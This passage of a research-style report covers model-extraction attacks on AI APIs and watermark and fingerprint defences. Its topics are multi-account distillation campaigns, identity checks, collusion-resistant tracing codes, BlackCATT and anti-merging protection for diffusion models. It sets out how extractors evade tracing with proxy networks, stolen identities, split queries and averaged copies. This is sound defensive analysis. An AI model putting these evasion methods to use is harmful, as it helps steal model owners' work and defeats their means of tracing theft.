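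Language models avoid part of the problem because their answers vary anyway, so each account can have its own key. But spreading the queries still dilutes each key's mark. If a student model learns each key's preferred words in proportion to that key's share of the training data, the amount of text a test needs grows with the square of the number of accounts. In a search through a million accounts, the test might need 23,000 tokens for an even chance of detecting a student trained entirely on text marked with one key. If the training text came equally from 35 accounts, each with its own key, the test would need about 28 million tokens.

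If all accounts share one key, splitting the queries among them doesn't weaken the mark. The owner can then show that the student is a copy but not who made it, as with DAWN's pooled test.

### How many accounts distillers are said to use

Szyller and colleagues assume "a few tens" of colluders, meaning real customers who cooperate. They treat Sybil accounts as a separate problem, which they expect the owner to control through registration checks. Since early 2026, AI companies have described campaigns with hundreds or thousands of accounts, with most campaigns each run on behalf of a single laboratory. The assumption about cooperating customers may therefore be right, but the defense then depends on stopping Sybil accounts.

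Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In its February post, it attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. The letter cited 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the Alibaba figure to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and described campaigns by several other laboratories.

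The last column below shows the share of answers an owner would have to alter to give the average account 27 trigger items. DAWN doesn't work on text, so the column only shows how thinly the queries were spread across accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account | Altered answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | 670 | 4% |
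| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 | 2% |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 860 | 3% |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 56 | 48% |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 | 1% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 270 | 10% |

Counting accounts alone understates how well DAWN could trace these campaigns. Its limit of 3,700 accounts applies to an extraction with 100,000 queries, and these campaigns were far larger. Tracing depends on how many queries each account sends. If 1% of answers are altered, an account needs 2,700 queries to collect 27 trigger items. Zhipu's accounts averaged at least that many, as did Moonshot's in the February figures, where "hundreds" of accounts sent 3.4 million requests. The accounts in the other rows averaged far fewer, but a few of them may have sent enough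 for the owner to trace.

The counts come from Anthropic's own investigations and don't show how much of the traffic became training data. Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the answers. One proxy network in the February post managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing could make even a heavily used account fail DAWN's 50% test, as with a reseller's account.

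Other American companies and the US government describe similar activity in less detail. Just Security reports that in February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Google published a report on distillation attacks the same year. A White House memo in April mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. MeriTalk reports that the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied.

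The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The embassy had also said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

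### Identity checks

Szyller and colleagues suggest phone and credit-card checks, which make each additional account more expensive but do little against operators who buy stolen identities. In its September report, Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen cards. These services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, whose accounts would pass an identity check. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from homes.

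Anthropic says it now asks for identification when an account shows signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans customers who don't provide it. Most customers are therefore not asked, but the model's owner has to notice a suspicious account first. Two warning signs, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, are accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and a sudden wave of new accounts. Spreading queries over many accounts weakens the first sign. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each, no more than an ordinary customer might send. Opening accounts gradually would weaken the second sign.

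### Grouping accounts

An owner can also look for accounts that seem to belong together. Szyller and colleagues suggest comparing IP addresses and query patterns, and cite earlier systems that detect fake accounts by their clicks or protect online votes from fake accounts. They didn't test any of these methods on API customers.

The February post gives examples of such extraction. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A prompt that looks harmless by itself is a sign of extraction when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

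Some of these signs, such as a shared payment card or network address, may lead only to a proxy service. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Grouping those accounts by network would mix the traffic of all three laboratories and perhaps some ordinary proxy customers. Prompts or metadata might separate them, but only the model's owner has these records.

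Anthropic has not published error rates for its grouping methods in either post. Even a low rate of false matches could affect many honest customers, because they far outnumber the fraudulent accounts. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent, and a method flags 90% of them but also 1% of the honest ones. It flags 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are honest. If it flags only 0.1% of honest accounts, that share falls to about 18%. An owner might therefore use grouping to decide whom to ask for identification, but still be unable to use it as proof in court.

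The pooled watermark test can tolerate such mistakes. An owner could register all 14,450 flagged accounts as one group before testing the suspect's model. The honest customers in the group would add trigger items that the suspect's model matches only by luck, but the thief's items would probably still stand out. The judge would need to confirm only that the owner fixed the group in advance, without having to trust the grouping itself. Sander and colleagues' test on partly overlapping collections of text suggests that something similar may work for language models if the owner can see the student's probabilities.

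A positive result would show that the suspect's model learned from answers sent to this group, but not that the suspect controlled any of the accounts. According to the September report, SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' requests. Even a perfect grouping of those accounts would lead only to the intermediaries. MiniMax is said to have run its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it.

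## Codes that identify colluders

A thief with two accounts can compare the answers each one receives and discard whatever differs. Sellers of films, music and software faced the same problem with individually marked copies. The codes developed for them are designed on the assumption that buyers will compare their copies.

### The marking assumption

In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw describe how colluders compare their copies and change the places that differ to hide who leaked the file. The colluders see nothing to change where the copies agree, a limit researchers call the marking assumption.

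*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* illustrates these codes with a distributor who sends a film to reviewers before its release. Every scene exists in two slightly different versions, 0 and 1, and each reviewer gets a different sequence of versions, called a codeword. Colluding reviewers can take each scene from any of their copies, but if all their copies have version 1 of a scene, the film they leak will have version 1 too.

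The distributor wants to identify at least one colluder and almost never accuse an innocent reviewer. It can't expect to identify every colluder, because they may leak one colluder's copy unchanged, and that copy contains no trace of the others.

Suppose three reviewers get copies with only two marked scenes. Ann's codeword is 11, Ben's is 01 and Cleo's is 00. Ann and Cleo can combine their copies to produce Ben's codeword, 01, so he gets the blame.

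The distributor can prevent this by using 100 scenes and secretly dividing them into two groups:

| Reviewer | 50 scenes in group X | 50 scenes in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | All version 1 | All version 1 |
| Ben | All version 0 | All version 1 |
| Cleo | All version 0 | All version 0 |

If the leaked film has version 1 anywhere in group X, Ann took part, because only her copy has version 1 there. If the film has version 0 anywhere in group Y, Cleo took part. Otherwise the distributor names Ben. To frame him, Ann and Cleo would have to use version 0 throughout group X and version 1 throughout group Y. Their copies differ in every scene, so they can't tell which scenes belong to which group. Even if they know that each group has 50 scenes, they have about one chance in 10²⁹ of guessing the division correctly.

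This rule depends completely on the marking assumption. If a damaged scene in group X looks like version 1, the distributor accuses Ann even if she had nothing to do with the leak.

### How long a codeword has to be

The three-reviewer code needs another group of scenes for every additional reviewer, so it works only for a small group. Boneh and Shaw found shorter codes, and Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) reduced the length to roughly the square root of theirs.

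In Tardos's code, the distributor secretly picks a probability p for each scene and gives each reviewer version 1 with that probability. It matters that p varies between scenes, because if it were always one half, three colluders could look innocent by using the version that only one of them had whenever their copies differed. Their copies would agree in a quarter of the scenes, and there all three would match the leak. In the remaining scenes, one of the three would match. Each colluder would therefore match the leak in half the scenes on average, just like an innocent reviewer. When p is close to 0 or 1, the colluders usually all have the same version, so they can't do this.

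Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, apply a later form of the code to neural networks, based on Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*. To find the colluders, they give every recipient a score. If the leak contains a version that recipients had probability p of getting, then

- a recipient who has that version gains √((1 − p)/p) points;
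- a recipient who doesn't have it loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.

Matching the leak on a version that one recipient in a hundred has adds about 10 points to a recipient's score, and a mismatch subtracts only 0.1. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, so after m positions the score is typically within a few multiples of √m of zero. The colluders supplied everything in the leak, so their combined score grows in proportion to m, and the average score among c colluders grows as m/c. For m/c to clearly exceed √m, m has to grow with the square of c.

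For n recipients and an error probability of ε, Tardos's code has a length proportional to c² × log(n/ε). Tardos also proves that no code can do better by more than a constant factor for reasonable error probabilities. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* gives the constant as 100, although its version of the formula multiplies ln n by a separate security parameter. With Tardos's logarithm, a million accounts and an error probability of one in a million, the length is

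100 × c² × ln(10¹²), or about 2,763 × c².

Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* replaces the arbitrary constants in Tardos's analysis with better ones, which shortens the code to about a quarter of its length.

| Colluders | Positions with the constant of 100 | Positions with the shorter code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 69,000 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 276,000 | 69,000 |
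| 35 | 3.4 million | 850,000 |

Codes this long are impractical for an API. Suppose the two versions of each position are the model's real answer and a wrong one. An account that receives all the positions then gets the wrong answer at about half of them. Protection against just two colluders requires about 5,500 wrong answers per account, or 1,400 with the shorter code, whereas DAWN alters about 27 answers in a 100,000-query extraction of the 256-class model. With 35 colluders, even the shorter code has more positions than that extraction has queries.

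### Colluders who mix their texts

A film has scenes to carry the codeword, but a language model's text has no obvious equivalent. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach create one in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*. They start from a watermark that a text either has or lacks:

1. The owner makes two secret keys for every position in the codeword, one for 0 and one for 1, and gives each account a codeword from a tracing code.
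2. The model writes its answer in blocks, each just unpredictable enough to hold the watermark.
3. For each block, the software picks a position at random and uses the key for the account's bit at that position.
4. To read a suspicious text, the owner tests it with every key. Each position comes out as 0, as 1, or as blank if neither key's mark is there.
5. The tracing code compares the result with every account's codeword.

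Colluders can mix and rearrange their texts, but those texts are marked only with keys that their own accounts use. Any bit the owner recovers therefore almost certainly belongs to at least one colluder, so the marking assumption follows from the construction.

The main theorem says that if the text contains enough of the colluders' blocks, the owner will name at least one colluder and no innocent customer, except with negligible probability. It covers any strategy that the colluders can compute efficiently, up to the number of colluders that the code is designed for. It requires that:

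- no efficient program without the keys can tell marked answers from unmarked ones (undetectability);
- unrelated text almost never tests positive;
- a single block is enough to detect the underlying watermark, even when users choose their prompts in response to earlier answers;
- the model can continue an answer from any given beginning;
- the tracing code tolerates a certain share of blank positions.

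Earlier guarantees covered only one answer to one prompt. To show why this isn't enough, the paper describes a contrived watermark that switches off whenever the prompt already contains marked text. This watermark satisfies the old definition, but a user can defeat it by pasting an answer back into the chat. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach prove that an existing scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir meets the stricter requirement, provided the blocks survive word for word. They conjecture that two newer schemes, which tolerate some editing, meet it too.

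The number of blocks is a practical obstacle. Because the software picks positions at random, some come up many times before others come up at all. To recover every position of a codeword of length L, except with probability e^(−λ), the text needs

L × (ln L + λ) blocks.

For the 11,000-position code against two colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this is about 256,000 blocks. If half the positions could stay blank, a code of the same length would need only about 8,200. But codes that tolerate blanks are longer, and the one used in the paper's analysis has what the paper calls "very large constants". Detecting that a text is marked still takes only one block.

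The guarantee is much weaker if the watermark isn't undetectable. Colluders who could tell which blocks share a key might publish only blocks for one position, and the owner would then recover only one bit. The paper's theorem for this case requires the published text to contain nearly everything the colluders received from the model. The green-list watermark isn't undetectable, so it gets this weaker guarantee at best.

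None of this covers a student model trained on the answers, because the theorem applies to texts that at least approximately contain the original blocks, and a student mostly generates new text. Undetectability probably also makes a student harder for the owner to trace. Training is a computation done without the keys, and no such computation can tell text with an undetectable watermark from ordinary text. The student might memorise some marked passages, but it probably wouldn't carry the mark into new ones.

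### Averaging marked copies of a model

Colluders can do more when they hold the model's weights. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. A central server, the aggregator, combines their updates and sends each participant a copy after every round. Two participants can collude by averaging their copies weight by weight, which needs no training data and little computation. The merged model still performs well. One participant could also pose as two to get a second copy.

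Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues designed BlackCATT for this situation. All participants' copies share the same trigger pictures, 250 by default, but each copy learns a different set of labels for them, so 250 queries are enough to test a suspect's model against every participant. In the 100-class experiments, the threshold for an accusation after 250 queries works out to about 313 points. A participant reaches it with 34 matches if each is on a label that they had a 1-in-100 chance of being assigned.

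However, neural networks violate the marking assumption. If one copy labels a trigger picture "apple" and another labels it "tractor", their average may label it "lamp", which identifies neither colluder. Two members of the group had earlier used similar codes, but only with a small network and handwritten digits. In larger networks, ordinary training left too many of these useless labels.

BlackCATT's remedy is to rehearse the collusion during training. For participant j, the aggregator picks five others, averages j's weights with those of each one, and adds this term to the training objective:

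Σ min(CE(W_j, θ_jm), CE(W_m, θ_jm)), summed over the five partners m.

Here θ_jm is the average of the two models, W_j and W_m are the two participants' trigger labels, and CE is the classification error. Because only the smaller error counts, the merged model needs to follow the labels of only one participant, either j or m. The aggregator also adjusts the trigger pictures, which begin as random noise, so that small differences between copies produce different labels.

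Copies with different marks diverge, and an update that helps one can harm another. To limit this, a second addition has the aggregator run unlabelled pictures through the copies and penalise differences from the average model. Paintings from WikiArt worked for this even though the main task was unrelated to art.

The table shows how often Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues failed to identify a colluder when the owner used the final trigger set. Participants could steal the model after any round, so the tests include earlier versions.

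| Network and task | Round of the theft | Ordinary accuracy | Missed with 2 colluders | Missed with 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10 classes | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

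The final models are well protected against two colluders, although each figure comes from only 100 random collusions, so the true escape rate could be a few per cent even where the measured rate is zero. Early thefts are a serious weakness, because by round 250 both models were within about a percentage point of their final accuracy, and two colluders usually escaped. An owner who still has the trigger set from round 250 misses only 8% of such pairs for ResNet18, but 63% for VGG16. The owner doesn't know when the theft happened, so they have to try several trigger sets. Adjusting the pictures five times per round instead of once also helps. It cut ResNet18's escape rate from 72% to 43%, but lowered its best accuracy by one percentage point.

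Splicing the copies, by taking each whole layer from a randomly chosen colluder, mostly failed to hide the colluders. They did better when they averaged their copies, set the smallest weights to zero and fine-tuned the result on their combined data. Setting more weights to zero hid more colluders but also lowered accuracy. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues conclude that detection remains likely with up to three colluders on the 10-class task and four on the 100-class task. In this field, a 50% chance of getting caught often counts as a sufficient deterrent.

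With 20 participants and the same error rate, Tardos's formula with the constant of 100 would require about 42,000 positions to trace five colluders. BlackCATT often needs only 250. One reason is probably that labels from 100 classes carry more information than two versions of a scene. Another is that colluders who average their weights can't choose the merged model's answer to each trigger picture, whereas Tardos's guarantee covers colluders who choose every position strategically. BlackCATT has no comparable guarantee of catching a colluder.

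It does have a formula for limiting false accusations, but the formula assumes that the trigger pictures are independent of the labels, and adjusting the pictures weakens that assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore checked the formula at an error rate of 10%, high enough to measure. At that setting, the method accused somebody in 8.4% of tests on 250 independently trained models, and an innocent participant in at most 4.2% of tests on merged models. At the intended rate of one in a million, their experiments produced no false accusations, but they ran far too few tests to confirm a rate that low.

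Participants also have to trust whoever runs the aggregator, who holds every copy and could leak one and blame its recipient. Symmetric fingerprinting has the same weakness.

### Copies that stop working when merged

In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to stop colluders from getting a usable merged model in the first place. They give each customer's copy of a text-to-image model its own 48-bit mark, or "fingerprint". The mark is in the decoder, the part that produces the final image, and a detector can read it from any picture the model generates. On unmodified copies, the detector gets about 99.6% of the bits right.

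Averaging two copies often defeats this kind of mark. Two random 48-bit strings agree on about half their bits, and the merged model keeps those. Where the strings differ, its output matches each colluder's string about half the time. The output therefore matches each colluder's string on about 75% of the bits, but Fei and colleagues require at least 41 of 48, or about 85%. After two copies were averaged, verification at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 succeeded only 41% to 53% of the time for their mark and four earlier ones.

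Fei and colleagues' defence changes the weights in each customer's copy so that the changes cancel out within that copy but not when copies are averaged. Suppose two consecutive layers each multiply a number by a weight. One customer's copy uses 2 and then 0.5, and another's uses −4 and then −0.25, so both leave the number unchanged. If the customers average their copies, the weights become −1 and 0.125, and the merged model multiplies the number by −0.125. The defence scales weights and flips their signs in this way, and also shuffles the order of the channels differently for each customer, while each copy works exactly as before.

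FID measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, and a lower score is better. A merge of two unprotected copies scored 23.6, about as good as the original model, while a merge of two protected copies scored 79.5. Even with 20 colluders, the merged model produced badly distorted pictures. Colluders who want a good model therefore have to release one copy intact, and its 48 bits identify the customer.

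Fei and colleagues give two reasons for not using a tracing code. Existing marks may hold too few bits, and a code can identify colluders only after they have made the merged model. The first reason is convincing because Tardos's formula requires thousands of positions against just two colluders among a million customers.

Their protection depends on colluders being unable to undo the changes. The protected part has 128 channels, and two colluders could run the same pictures through both copies to look for channels that respond alike. If they lined up the channels and corrected the scales, averaging might work again. Fei and colleagues analyse how complex this alignment would be, but the merging methods in their main tests don't attempt it: averaging, picking each weight at random from one copy or the other, taking a power mean, and keeping the larger of the two weights.

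This defence wouldn't suit federated learning, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out, because participants there need to combine their updates.

### Colluders who hold only answers

Making copies incompatible doesn't prevent extraction through an API. Fei and colleagues' changes leave every copy's output the same, so a surrogate trained on that output doesn't pick them up. Rehearsing collusion, as BlackCATT does, is also harder because the API's owner doesn't train the surrogate and can only choose the answers it is trained on. The owner could train practice surrogates on the combined answers of several accounts and see which wrong labels survive, much as *DeepTracer* does for a single copier. But the thief may use a different network or filter the answers differently.

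API owners have one advantage over film distributors, because their logs show which account received each answer. When 35 accounts split the photographs among them, DAWN needs 945 altered answers, 27 from each account. A code that didn't use the logs, and instead assigned each wrong label to half of all accounts, would need about 60,000 wrong labels in the surrogate to identify one of the 35 among a million accounts. That number is so large because it grows with the square of the number of colluders. Codes are therefore unnecessary as long as the accounts only divide the work and the owner's logs are trustworthy.

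They become useful if the owner gives different accounts different answers to the same photograph, which lets the thief compare accounts. A small code can handle two colluders who discard every disagreement:

1. The owner's keyed hash selects about 160 of every 100,000 photographs and prepares one wrong label for each.
2. A second hash, which includes the account number, decides which accounts get the wrong label. Each account has an even chance.
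3. Two colluding accounts send all 100,000 photographs and drop those with conflicting labels. This removes about 80 of the 160, but in about 40 cases both accounts received the same wrong label.
4. The surrogate learns those 40 labels. An unrelated account has a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, of being assigned all of them.

Even with a million accounts, this would name an innocent customer less than once in a million cases. Each account gets about 80 wrong answers in 100,000, around three times DAWN's rate but far fewer than Tardos's code requires. Fewer are enough because the calculation assumes that colluders use a particular strategy, whereas Tardos's code allows for any. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate memorises every wrong label, but real surrogates don't always do so.

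This code quickly fails as more accounts collude. With c accounts, a wrong label survives only if all of them received it, which happens with probability 2⁻ᶜ. To leave 40 wrong labels after ten accounts compare their answers, the owner would need to mark about 41,000 of every 100,000 photographs, and honest customers would get wrong answers to a fifth of their queries. The thief would pay for ten times as many queries as with one account.
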